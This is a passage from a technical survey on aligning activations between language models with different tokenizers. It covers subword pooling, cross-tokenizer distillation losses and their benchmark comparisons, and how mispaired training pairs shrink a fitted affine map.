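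$$\bar y = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} y(p_k) = \underbrace{W x(p_m) + b}_{\text{correct partner}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1} W\big(x(p_k) - x(p_m)\big)}_{\text{error from averaging}}$$

Keeping only the last token gives $y(p_m)$, which has no error in this ideal case. Taking the mean adds an error even though the models are perfectly related. The source model can't correct for this error, because it never computed $x(p_1), \dots, x(p_{m-1})$.

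The error for " unbelievable" is one third of the difference between the states after "The unbel" and "The unbelievable", plus one third of the difference between the states after "The unbeliev" and "The unbelievable". If the states after the two unfinished prefixes are similar, the average lies about two thirds of the way from the state after the finished word to those earlier states.

Borrowing ahead does the same. Because the least-squares sum splits as shown earlier, fitting Qwen3's state after " unbelievable" to three separate Ministral-3 states gives the same map as fitting it to their average with a weight of three. So whenever the source has a single token in a window, Gorbett and Jana's rule is equivalent to mean pooling on the target side, with more weight on words that the target splits into more tokens.

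*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that training on next-token prediction pulls each state towards the vector of the token that follows, and that a pooled vector inherits this. If so, averaging Ministral-3's late-layer states over the word would blend predictions of "iev", of "able" and of whatever follows the word. Only the last is comparable with what Qwen3 predicts after " unbelievable". *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* represents a segment's output by its last token for this reason, because the token after it begins the next segment. For attention to a segment, the paper instead adds up the contributions of all its tokens, because a later token takes in a weighted sum over all of them.

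### Evidence from words split into several tokens

Research on pooling is older than the current models. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine methods on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, in nine languages. They trained small classifiers to predict grammatical properties of a word from its pooled activations. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

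| Property | mBERT, first token | mBERT, last token | XLM-RoBERTa, first token | XLM-RoBERTa, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case of Finnish nouns | 33.0 | 90.7 | 49.6 | 94.4 |
| Gender of Czech adjectives | 41.5 | 77.1 | 41.6 | 73.5 |
| Case of Arabic nouns | 76.5 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 74.5 |

The Arabic task was the only one of fourteen in which the first token did better. Learned weights gave the best results overall, but their lead over most other methods wasn't statistically significant. They usually came close to choosing the last token, giving it the highest weight in 81.5% of cases for XLM-RoBERTa and 83.7% for mBERT.

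These results need care when applied to left-to-right models like Qwen3. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa read text in both directions, so even the first token's activation can reflect the end of the word. In a left-to-right model it can't, so the first token should do even worse. The languages tested also favour the last token, because Finnish and Czech mark case and gender mostly at the ends of words, and Ács and colleagues had no data for a language that relies strongly on prefixes.

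In their count, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa split only 58 of the 2,800 words in the test data identically, and 51 of those were single tokens. Yet the last token was the same in 44.7% of cases. Last tokens thus often match even when the splits differ, which should help pairing in the early layers, where the token itself makes up most of the activation.

Averaging the states of a word's pieces can work better than using the last state when a model leaves the information spread over the pieces. *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) examines a model that translates Finnish into English one character at a time. Predicting a word's part of speech from the state at its last character was 88.16% accurate, compared with 94.80% from the average over all its characters. The last state may also fall short for text that a current tokenizer splits into single bytes. As Yang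 and colleagues found, models differ in how early they assemble characters into words, and where assembly is incomplete, the last state isn't enough.

Two comparisons on left-to-right language models had different results. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how models and people group concepts, tests the first token, the last token and the average as representations of a word that the tokenizer splits. The average was the most consistent choice across models and prompts. Li and colleagues had better results with the last token when they initialised a new vocabulary, and suggest that training on next-token prediction favours it.

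The difference makes sense given the two purposes. Grouping "sparrow" with "robin" requires a stable representation of the word's meaning, which a vector that combines all of the word's pieces may provide. A new token's vector has to make the model continue the text correctly, which is closer to what a map between activations needs. The vocabulary experiment is therefore more relevant here, although it measured how well the initialised models performed, not how much variance a map explains.

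### Evidence from whole texts

Most recent comparisons pool a whole prompt or document. How the mean compares with the last token there should depend on where the relevant information is. Suppose each of $m$ activations contains a signal of strength $s$ and independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The last token has a signal-to-noise ratio of $s/\sigma$, and the mean has

$$\frac{s}{\sigma / \sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

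If only the last activation contains the signal, averaging shrinks the signal to $s/m$, and the ratio becomes $s/(\sqrt{m}\,\sigma)$. So averaging improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt m$ when all $m$ activations contain the signal, and worsens it by the same factor when only the last one does. These factors assume independent noise, but activations in the same text have much in common, so the true ratio after averaging is lower in both cases.

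Sadeghi and Becker's results fit this. They measured how well a direction in activation space separates true from false answers to questions, and positive from negative restaurant and shop reviews. Their score is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Concept and model | Last token | Mean, difference | Maximum, difference |
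|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

The mean was worse for truthfulness, significantly so in Llama and Gemma, and slightly but not significantly better for sentiment. An answer may become false only with its final words, while a review usually expresses its sentiment throughout. The large losses for the maximum are less informative, because Sadeghi and Becker scored every token with the direction fitted on last tokens and kept the highest score. Those losses show that a direction fitted at the end of a text works poorly elsewhere in it. A map fitted only on the ends of texts may have the same weakness.

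The other studies also differ on whether the mean or the last token is better. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) gets better steering vectors from the mean for capturing which language a text is in. Nearly every token reflects the language, while the last token is often just punctuation. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trains Llama-3.2-3B on two classification tasks. The mean is ahead on one by 0.864 to 0.853, and the last token is ahead on the other by 0.866 to 0.851. These differences are small, and the training can adapt the model to either choice.

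In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token works best for detecting environmental content in sentences, while the maximum over tokens works best for social and governance content. One explanation the paper gives is that the environmental task is so easy that the last token's summary is enough. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares the last token with averages over the last five or ten tokens. On one dataset, the averages often match or slightly beat the last token in the middle layers. On the other, they are less stable and often worse.

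*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the last token's vector becomes a much worse summary as the input gets longer, while the mean stays more stable. Its explanation is that a change in an early token can reach the last token's vector only through attention, and this influence can shrink quickly over many layers. The mean also includes the early token's own activation, so it responds to the change directly.

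These findings provide little evidence about pooling inside a window. Windows in ordinary English are short, and Ognev and colleagues' counts show that most have just one token in every model. Even when a word is split, the distance is short, as from " unbel" to "able". The longer windows in Khmer or Amharic are a better comparison, but even these contain perhaps a dozen tokens, not thousands.

### Pooling whole texts to avoid pairing

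Pooling a whole text gives one vector per model, so there are no positions to pair. Gorbett and Jana measure the overall similarity of two models' representations this way, averaging the final activations over each text and comparing the averages. This works well for that purpose because it requires only that both models receive the same text.

Averaging over whole documents has two weaknesses as a way to fit a map for individual positions. First, the averages depend on the tokenizers. The number 1337 contributes four activations to Qwen3's average and two to Llama 3.2's, so a text full of numbers shifts the two averages by different amounts. Averaging only the final token of each word, one of the methods in *PoolBench*, would remove most of this difference. Second, averaging removes most of what varies from one token to the next. Averages of whole documents hardly vary along the directions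 that distinguish a verb from a noun, or a finished word from an unfinished one. Ridge regression then shrinks the map along those directions, and the map will reproduce the topic of a text better than the state at any particular token. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) also cautions that if the mean aligns better with another model than the last token does, this could be due to one part of the text or to the combination of several parts.

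When a task calls for an average, a researcher can still fit the map on last tokens at shared boundaries, then apply it to every source token and average the results. Because the map is affine, this gives the same vector as mapping the average. For example, a researcher can estimate a review's sentiment from the whole text while fitting the map only on pairs in which both models have processed the same characters.

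## What cross-tokenizer distillation offers

People who train one language model to imitate another run into the same mismatch, and they have compared several ways of handling it. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

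where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The formula only makes sense if both models predict at the same point in the text and choose from the same list of tokens.

Different tokenizers break the first requirement wherever their token boundaries differ, and they break the second at every position. After "The", Qwen3 can predict " unbelievable" as one token, while Ministral-3 has to start with " unbel".

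Fitting an activation map involves only the first problem, because the least-squares formula uses the two models' activation vectors and not their vocabularies. The exception is the last layer, where a state is mostly a prediction of the next token. A last-layer map from Qwen3 to Ministral-3 has to turn a state that predicts " unbelievable" into one that predicts " unbel". The direction also matters. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen3, the map turns predictions of "201", "20" and "2" into a prediction of "2". In the other direction, it has to spread Qwen3's prediction of "2" over the 111 Llama tokens that begin with that digit, and Qwen3's state may contain little about the digits after it.

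### Comparing the probability of the same text

Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, get round the vocabulary problem by comparing how probable each model finds the text that actually comes next. Their method, ALM, has four steps:

1. Tokenize the text with both tokenizers and run each model once.
2. Find the windows between shared boundaries, which they call chunks.
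3. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each window to get the window's probability under each model.
4. Penalise the difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose Qwen3 is the teacher and Ministral-3 is the student. After "The", Qwen3 gives " unbelievable" a probability of 0.02, while Ministral-3 gives " unbel" 0.1, then "iev" 0.5 and "able" 0.8, for a product of 0.04. The student's probability for the word is twice the teacher's, so the loss pushes it down.

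An ordinary KL divergence would need the probability of every other text that could fill the window, and there are infinitely many. ALM therefore distinguishes only two outcomes, the observed text and everything else. If $p$ and $q$ are the window's probabilities under the teacher and the student, its contribution to the loss is

$$f\big(p^{1/\tau} \,\|\, q^{1/\tau}\big) + f\big(1 - p^{1/\tau} \,\|\, 1 - q^{1/\tau}\big), \qquad f(a \,\|\, b) = a \log \frac{a}{b}$$

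For the example, with $\tau = 1$, this is about 0.006. Long windows have such small probabilities that they would contribute almost nothing without the temperature $\tau$. Minixhofer and colleagues set it to 100 in their main experiments, although $\tau = 5$ did slightly better when they varied it.

The paper describes this loss as an upper bound on the full divergence in its main text, but proves in its appendix that it is a lower bound. The appendix is right, because grouping outcomes together can reduce the divergence but never increase it. If two models assign the same probability to " unbelievable" but disagree about every alternative, the loss for that window is still zero.

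### Tokenization bias and comparable windows

Even the probabilities of the same window may not be comparable because of tokenization bias, the information a token sequence carries about the text that follows. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives an example with Llama 3, whose tokenizer has "122" as a single token. If the text so far is "111+11=12" and the last token is "12", Llama 3 will never predict "2" next, although 122 is the right answer.

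This bias also distorts the window probabilities. Suppose both models assign probability 0.90 to 122 and 0.05 to 12, and the text contains the wrong answer, 12, followed by a space. Llama's probability for the token "12" is 0.05, since that token means "12 and no further digit". Qwen3's probability for "1" followed by "2" is 0.95, since these tokens can also begin 122. ALM would measure a large disagreement even though both models assign the same probabilities to the two numbers.

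Minixhofer and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each window's probability by the probability that whitespace follows it:

$$p_{\text{debiased}} = p(\text{window}) \cdot \sum_{e \in B} p(e \mid \text{text up to the window's end})$$

where $B$ contains the tokens that begin with a space, a tab or a newline. In the example, Llama's 0.05 stays the same, because a space is certain once a digit is impossible. Qwen3's probability becomes 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.05, and the disagreement disappears.

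The correction works badly where whitespace is very unlikely, such as in the middle of a word, because it multiplies the window's probability by a number close to zero. ALM therefore drops a window if the teacher gives whitespace a probability below a threshold $\gamma$, set to 0.1.

They also tried filtering by the bias itself. For each token, they list the texts that its presence rules out. Llama's "12" rules out the numbers from 120 to 129, while Qwen3's "2" rules out nothing. The bias difference between tokenizations $A$ and $B$ of the same window is then roughly

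$$b = \max\Big( \sum_{d \in X_A \setminus X_B} u_A(d), \; \sum_{d \in X_B \setminus X_A} u_B(d) \Big)$$

where $X_A$ is the set of texts that $A$ rules out and $u_A(d)$ is how often the last token of $d$ occurs in a corpus. The filter keeps a window if $b$ is small. The approximation uses only the last token on each side, so a researcher can compute a table for all pairs of tokens in advance.

They tested these choices by moving models to a new tokenizer, with the original model as the teacher and a copy with the new vocabulary as the student. For Gemma 2 2B with Qwen 2's tokenizer, the average score on seven benchmarks was 54.1 without the whitespace correction and 55.5 with it. Adding the threshold gave 55.6, while the filter by bias difference scored 54.9. For Llama 3.2 3B with single bytes as tokens, the correction raised the average from 43.2 to 45.3. They conclude that the correction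 is highly beneficial, but in both cases the whole gain comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. The average of the other six benchmarks hardly changed. So the evidence that filtering windows improves distillation is weak, even though the bias is real.

### Distilling through bytes

*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts both models' predictions to bytes, which every tokenizer shares. For the teacher, the method adds up the probabilities of all token sequences consistent with the bytes so far. After "111+11=12", the sum includes the case in which "12" is the beginning of the token "122". With the probabilities above, the next byte is "2" with probability 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, whereas the token-level prediction was zero. This removes the tokenization bias at that point. An exact sum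 would take too long, so the method keeps only the ten most probable tokenizations.

The student gets ten small additional output layers, one for each of the first ten bytes of its next token. For a student token $t$ with bytes $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the loss is

$$-\log p_S(t) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[ -\log s_j(b_j) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid b_1, \dots, b_{j-1}) \,\|\, s_j\big) \Big]$$

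where $P_T$ is the teacher's distribution over the next byte and $s_j$ is the student's output layer for byte $j$. Both also depend on the text before the token. The first term trains the student's ordinary output layer, so that the byte layers can be thrown away afterwards.

For the token " result", the second layer should predict "r", the third "e" and so on. But the layers work in parallel, so the student has to predict the "e" without knowing that the previous byte was "r", while the teacher does know. Only the first byte gives a fair comparison. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the separate layers with a small transformer that processes the bytes in order, which would fix this.

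### Translating between two vocabularies

Three methods from 2026 keep the tokens and try to match more than the observed text. They respond to a failure in an earlier method, GOLD, which applies the KL divergence to tokens with the same spelling in both vocabularies. GOLD sorts each model's remaining probabilities and compares them by rank, so a number may be matched with an unrelated symbol. In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The student scored 2.6% on GSM8K with GOLD, compared with 10.3% after the same training without a teacher. The score fell because Qwen3 has no counterpart for any of Llama's 1,100 two- and three-digit tokens. The digit tokens had no useful target, and their probabilities were pushed down by the KL term on the shared tokens.

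X-Token uses a sparse matrix $W$ to translate the student's probabilities into the teacher's vocabulary. A student token with an identical teacher token gets a weight of 1 there. For any other student token, the method runs the teacher's tokenizer on its text and gives the pieces weights of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, keeping at most four. Llama's "201" becomes 90% "2", 9% "0" and 1% "1". The first piece gets nearly all the weight because it is the one that the teacher predicts next. The loss is then

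$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, \tilde p_S), \qquad \tilde p_S(t) \propto \sum_{s} W_{s,t} \, p_S(s)$$

This raised the GSM8K score to 15.5%. In a second version of the loss, Sreenivas and colleagues keep GOLD's direct matching and add near matches, such as "Hundreds" with "Hund". Which version is better depends on the teacher. With Qwen3-4B, the first averaged 38.9 on five benchmarks and the second 35.3. With Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model whose vocabulary includes Llama's number tokens, the first averaged 37.5 and the second 39.2. The user therefore has to check which important tokens lack a counterpart before choosing a version.

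The matrix also can't combine several student tokens into one teacher token, though it can split one student token into several teacher tokens. If the student splits numbers into digits and the teacher doesn't, the teacher's probability for "120" has no matching student token. This probably explains a poor result that *CSD* reports for X-Token. With Phi-4-mini as the teacher, Gemma 3 1B scored 1.7% on GSM8K, compared with 10.8% with no teacher.

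CSD stands for common-support distillation, and it handles both directions. In a window with one token on each side, it compares the probabilities of all the tokens that the two vocabularies share and puts the rest into a single remainder. Where one model has several tokens, it keeps all but the last fixed and lets the last one vary. If Llama has "120" and Qwen3 has "1", "2" and "0", it compares the ten numbers from 120 to 129. For a model with $m$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ in the window, the probability of the alternative that ends in token $u$ is

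$$q(u) = \Big[ \prod_{r=1}^{m-1} p(t_r \mid t_1, \dots, t_{r-1}) \Big] \, p(u \mid t_1, \dots, t_{m-1})$$

If Qwen3 gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and then "2" a probability of 0.8, the probabilities of the ten numbers from 120 to 129 add up to at most 0.72, and the remainder gets at least 0.28. ALM would compare only "120" with everything else. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and computing it requires no extra runs of either model. If both models have several tokens in a window, CSD compares only two outcomes, as ALM does.

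Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACTD*, take a simpler route. They map each teacher token to the first piece that the student's tokenizer makes of it, and keep only the teacher's 128 most probable tokens, because the long tail of improbable ones adds up to a lot of noise after mapping. With $p_j$ for the teacher's rescaled probability of its $j$-th token and $a_j$ for the student token it maps to, the loss is

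$$\sum_{j=1}^{128} \big| p_j - p_S(a_j) \big| + \lambda \sum_{v \notin \{a_j\}} p_S(v)$$

The second sum is the student's probability on all other tokens, and the method pushes it towards zero.

This formula, taken literally, goes wrong for numbers. Suppose the teacher is a Llama model, the student is Qwen3, and the teacher gives "201" a probability of 0.6, "20" 0.3 and "2" 0.1. All three map to "2", so the student should give "2" a probability of 1. But the formula compares the student's probability with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 separately, and with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is lowest when the student's probability is anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Adding up the teacher's probabilities for tokens with the same first piece would fix this.

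ACTD also differs from the other methods in pairing each student position with the nearest teacher boundary, even if the two don't coincide, as long as the matches never go backwards. With Qwen3 as the teacher and Ministral-3 as the student, " unbel" (ending at character 9) is paired with the earlier "The" (3), and "iev" (12) with the later " unbelievable" (16). At "iev" the student should predict "able", but the teacher has already finished the word and predicts what comes after it.

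### Exact scoring

Phan and colleagues compute the probability that a model would give to any token list from another BPE tokenizer. The idea is easiest to see with a model that has only the tokens "a" and "b". If the other tokenizer also has "ab", its first token can be "a" only if no "b" follows, because it would otherwise have merged the two. So

$$P(\text{first token is "a"}) = P(\text{text starts with "a"}) - P(\text{text starts with "ab"})$$

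If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the answer is 0.2. For a real BPE vocabulary, the method undoes the merges one at a time and subtracts a term whenever the last token could have been the left half of a merged token. The result is exact and has no tokenization bias.

Each subtraction can lead to more subtractions, so the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of merges. For real vocabularies, Phan and colleagues use an approximation that follows only the likely continuations, but it still takes about half a second to compute one token's probability. At that rate, scoring one token at each of 1,000 positions takes more than eight minutes. They scored at most five candidate tokens at a time and computed everything before training began. The exact calculation needs much less computation if the student's vocabulary consists of the first merges of the teacher's, because it then takes a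 constant number of model runs per token.

*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) uses a much cruder method. It adds up one model's log-probabilities over each word and divides the total evenly among the other model's tokens for that word. If the total for " unbelievable" is −3.9, each of Ministral-3's three tokens gets −1.3, even though "able" is far easier to predict than " unbel".

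### Head-to-head results

The table gives scores in percent for students trained on the text alone, with ALM, and with each paper's new method. The papers use different training budgets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Teacher and student | Test | Text alone | ALM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
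| Singh and colleagues | the same | MATH | 22.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Phan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 47.9 | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues (ACTD) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | five mathematics tests | 22.5 | 21.6 | 27.8 |
| Sreenivas and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 1B | five mixed tests | not given | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| *CSD* | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 1B | five mixed tests | 30.8 | 31.9 | 33.8 |
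| *CSD* | Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 1B | five mixed tests | 25.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 |

New methods nearly always beat their predecessors in the papers that introduce them, and ALM did too. When Minixhofer and colleagues distilled the same mathematics model into Gemma 2 2B, ALM scored 70.2% on GSM8K, compared with 67.2% for training on text alone. In ACTD's experiments, however, ALM did slightly worse than text alone. Some of the margins are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 2.1-point lead of exact scoring over ALM could be partly due to chance.

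Singh and colleagues are the exception in concluding that no method, including their own, wins consistently. They moved Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2's tokenizer and tested five methods on seven benchmarks. ALM combined with ordinary training was best on four, the byte method on two, and MinED, which matches tokens by edit distance, on one. On IFEval, the byte method scored 30.6, MinED 62.8 and the original model 66.3. When they moved the same model to single bytes, four methods each led on at least one benchmark, and every method reduced the MMLU score from 60.5 to below 40. Minixhofer and colleagues scored 57.0 on MMLU with ALM and ordinary training. They trained all the student's weights, whereas Singh and colleagues trained only small additions to some of them, so the training setup may matter more than the loss.

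CSD has the broadest evidence of any single method. It had the highest average for all four pairs of 1B students and teachers, and it also beat ALM with 8B students, by 56.7 to 54.1 with a Qwen teacher and by 59.0 to 54.8 with a Phi teacher. The NVIDIA group that developed CSD also developed X-Token, so an outside replication would be useful.

These rankings provide little evidence about how to pair positions. In CSD's experiments, all the methods use the same alignment by offsets, and X-Token shares its alignment with GOLD. The differences in their results come from how the methods handle the two vocabularies, which doesn't matter for an activation map below the last layers. ACTD changes both the alignment and the loss, so it is unclear which change helped.

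### What carries over to activation maps

Jiralerspong and Bricken, and later Ognev and colleagues, have already paired activations at the ends of windows much like those in ALM. However, a window's probability comes from the activations just before each of its tokens. For " unbelievable", these are Qwen3's state at "The" and Ministral-3's states at "The", " unbel" and "iev". Ministral-3's state at "able" is not used, because it predicts the text after the window. So how well two models agree on a window's probability is not direct evidence about the pair of activations at its end.

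ALM also has an optional loss that comes close to fitting an activation map. It adds a learned projection from the student's activations to the teacher's and penalises the distance between them at matched positions:

$$\sum_{\text{windows}} \big\lVert h^T_{\text{end}} - \mathrm{proj}(h^S_{\text{end}}) \big\rVert$$

A reimplementation should use the last token inside the window. The printed formula uses an index one past the end, probably by mistake. For the window that contains "The", the formula as printed would pair Qwen3's state at " unbelievable" with Ministral-3's state at " unbel".

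This loss lowered the average slightly, from 55.5 to 55.0, when Gemma 2 2B moved to Qwen 2's tokenizer. When Llama 3.2 3B moved to bytes, the loss raised the average from 45.3 to 47.0 and the MMLU score from 52.5 to 56.5. The Llama result is some evidence that activations at the ends of windows are worth matching, even between single bytes and whole words. But the student starts as a copy of the teacher and keeps training, so it can move its activations to wherever the projection works best. The result therefore doesn't test a fixed map between two fixed models. Minixhofer and colleagues also report benchmark scores, not variance explained.

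**Filtering and weighting pairs.** ALM's threshold would be easy to apply to activation pairs by keeping a pair if whitespace is a likely continuation at that boundary. The result depends on which model's probability is used. After "111+11=12", Llama's prediction already excludes another digit, so it may give whitespace a high probability and the pair would pass. Qwen3 gives "2" a high probability and whitespace a low one, which correctly marks the two states as different. Using the lower of the two models' probabilities would catch the mismatch in either direction. The rule also discards most positions in languages written without spaces, such as Chinese, where the precomputed table of bias differences would be a better choice.

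Weights work as well as a filter. If pair $i$ gets weight $w_i$, the least-squares problem becomes

$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \sum_i w_i \, \lVert W x_i + b - y_i \rVert^2$$

and keeps its closed-form solution, with weighted averages and sums in place of the ordinary ones. A natural choice is a weight that falls as the bias difference rises.

CSD uses weights in the opposite direction. It multiplies the loss by 5 for windows with several tokens on either side, which make up 1.8% of windows between Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. This raised the average from 32.9 without extra weight to 33.8, and a factor of 20 gave 33.9. These windows contain most of the numbers in the text, so they help a student that should learn arithmetic. A map for mathematical text may need the same emphasis, but there is little reason to favour harder-to-match pairs in a map for prose. Neither kind of weighting appears to have been tested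 on activation maps in published work.

Instead of choosing pairs, a researcher could move one model to the other's tokenizer and then match activations by position. Minixhofer and colleagues did the first step, moving Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2's tokenizer, and averaged the two models' next-token predictions with those of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The combination had an average score of 60.8, compared with 59.3 for the best of the three original models. Fitting activation maps to models converted this way seems to be untried.

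After conversion, the map describes a different model. Converting Llama reduced its average from 59.3 to 58.6, while converting Gemma reduced it from 58.0 to 55.1. Llama converts better but needs conversion less, since the Llama 3 and Qwen tokenizers already split most English text the same way. A map usually connects a model that has a useful tool to a model someone wants to study, and substituting a converted version of either weakens the result. ALM's activation loss could keep the converted model close to the original at shared boundaries, but new boundaries, such as those inside a word that was one token in the original, have no original activation to match.

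Gemma's average fell to 46.4 when the conversion also switched it to Qwen 2's special tokens. Qwen 2 has no start-of-text token, and Minixhofer and colleagues explain that models trained with one often direct much of their attention to it. A converted Gemma should therefore keep its start-of-text token, so its token $i + 1$ pairs with Qwen's token $i$.

Exact scoring gives the original model's probabilities for another tokenizer's tokens, but it doesn't produce one activation for each of those tokens, so it can't replace this kind of conversion.

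**Fitting on output probabilities.** The last idea to borrow is the kind of loss. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps by squared error and used the stitched model's next-token loss only as a test. One could instead choose the map so that the stitched model predicts what the target predicts:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \sum_{\text{shared boundaries}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{target}} \,\|\, p_{\text{stitched}}\big)$$

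The stitched model ends with the target's own output layer, so its distribution and the target's cover the same vocabulary. The ordinary KL divergence therefore works without $W$ matrices for tokens, remainders or bytes. The methods above would be necessary only for comparing the stitched model with the source. Nobody seems to have published an affine map fitted this way between models with different tokenizers.

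The loss gives no weight to activation differences that don't affect the target's predictions, which is useful for stitching. It still needs shared boundaries, since a comparison at " unbel" would have no Qwen3 state to start from. It also has no closed-form solution, and every step of the fit has to run the target's later layers. A map can produce the right predictions from activations quite unlike the target's own, so a sparse autoencoder or probe built on the target's activations might fail on the mapped ones. A researcher who wants to transfer such tools should keep the squared error in the loss.

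## How wrong pairs distort a fitted affine map

Every pairing rule produces some wrong pairs. Comparisons that ignore whitespace match some full stops with paragraph breaks, borrowing deliberately gives some positions a partner that covers different text, and same-index pairing gets most positions wrong in a long text. The harm to the fitted map depends mainly on whether the errors are random.

### Random errors shrink the map

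Subtract each model's average activation, so that both sets are centred, and suppose that correct pairs satisfy

$$y_i = W x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

with noise $\varepsilon_i$ that is uncorrelated with $x_i$. Now give a random fraction $e$ of the source activations a target activation from somewhere else in the corpus. This $e$ is the mispairing rate. Write $\Sigma$ for the average of $x_i x_i^\top$. A correct pair contributes $W\Sigma$, on average, to the average of $y_i x_i^\top$. A wrong pair contributes zero, because its two vectors have nothing to do with each other. With many pairs, the least-squares map is therefore

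$$\hat W = (1-e)\, W \Sigma\, \Sigma^{-1} = (1-e)\, W$$

The fitted map has the right form but is scaled down by a factor of $1-e$, an effect statisticians call attenuation. *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (2020) traces the finding to a 1965 paper by Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan on mismatched survey records.

The effect on the score depends on the test pairs as well. Let $R$ be the variance that the true $W$ explains on correct pairs. Expanding the squared error for a shrunken map $cW$, tested on pairs with a mispairing rate of $e'$, gives a score of

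$$2c(1-e')R - c^2 R$$

With $c = 1-e$, this is $(1-e)^2 R$ on test pairs that are as badly mispaired as the training pairs, and $(1-e^2)R$ on correct pairs. For $R = 0.70$:

| Mispairing rate | Score on equally mispaired pairs | Score on correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| 0.10 | 0.567 | 0.693 |
| 0.20 | 0.448 | 0.672 |
| 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.525 |
| 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.068 |

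At a mispairing rate of 0.10, a researcher would measure a score of 0.567 and might conclude that the two models have much less in common than they do. The map is nearly as good as one fitted on perfect pairs. Almost all of the drop in score comes from the test pairs, since even the true $W$ would score only 0.56 on them. Under random mispairing, cleaning the test set is therefore more useful than cleaning the training set.

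The shrinkage can still matter for some uses. For example, a steering vector passed through this map points in the right direction but is 10% too short.

*Linear Regression with Sparsely Permuted Data* (Slawski and Ben-David, 2017) provides a real example, though not from language models. Slawski and Ben-David took 93,935 readings from ocean buoys and predicted air temperature from wind, humidity and sea temperature. Then they split the file in two and merged the halves again by latitude and longitude. Many readings share a location, so some got the wrong partner. The mean squared error was 0.259 on the original data and 0.594 on the merged data, but on held-out readings merging raised it only from 0.260 to 0.276. The formulas above give a similar held-out error. The original fit explained about 90% of the variance, so an error of 0.594 corresponds to a mispairing rate of about 7.5%, which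 predicts a held-out error of 0.272.

### More data does not remove the bias

Using more pairs $N$ to estimate $W$ reduces sampling noise but does not change the fraction $e$ of the map that is missing from the estimate.

For a rough comparison, take a source with 4,096 coordinates, $R = 0.70$ and $e = 0.10$. Without a ridge penalty, sampling noise lowers the score on correct pairs by about

$$\big(1 - (1-e)^2 R\big) \, \frac{d_s}{N} = 0.433 \times \frac{4096}{N}$$

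The bias lowers it by $e^2 R = 0.007$. Noise lowers it by the same amount at about 250,000 pairs. With the 100 million pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, the noise would be negligible and the bias would still be 0.007. With the 12,800 pairs that Sadeghi and Becker used, noise would lower it by about 0.14 in an unpenalised fit, even if every pair were correct. So it makes sense to discard doubtful pairs in a large fit, but they may be worth keeping in a small one.

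As with anchors, though, the remaining pairs may not be a random sample. For linked records, *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) calls estimates that use only the safe matches "naive", because selecting those matches can introduce bias.

### Wrong partners are usually neighbours

The derivation assumed that a wrong partner is unrelated to the right one. In practice, it is usually a token or two away in the same text. Suppose the source activation $x_i$ gets the target activation from position $j$, and write $C$ for the average of $x_j x_i^\top$ over such pairs. If the noise at position $j$ is unrelated to $x_i$, the fit becomes

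$$\hat W = W \big[ (1-e) I + e\, C \Sigma^{-1} \big]$$

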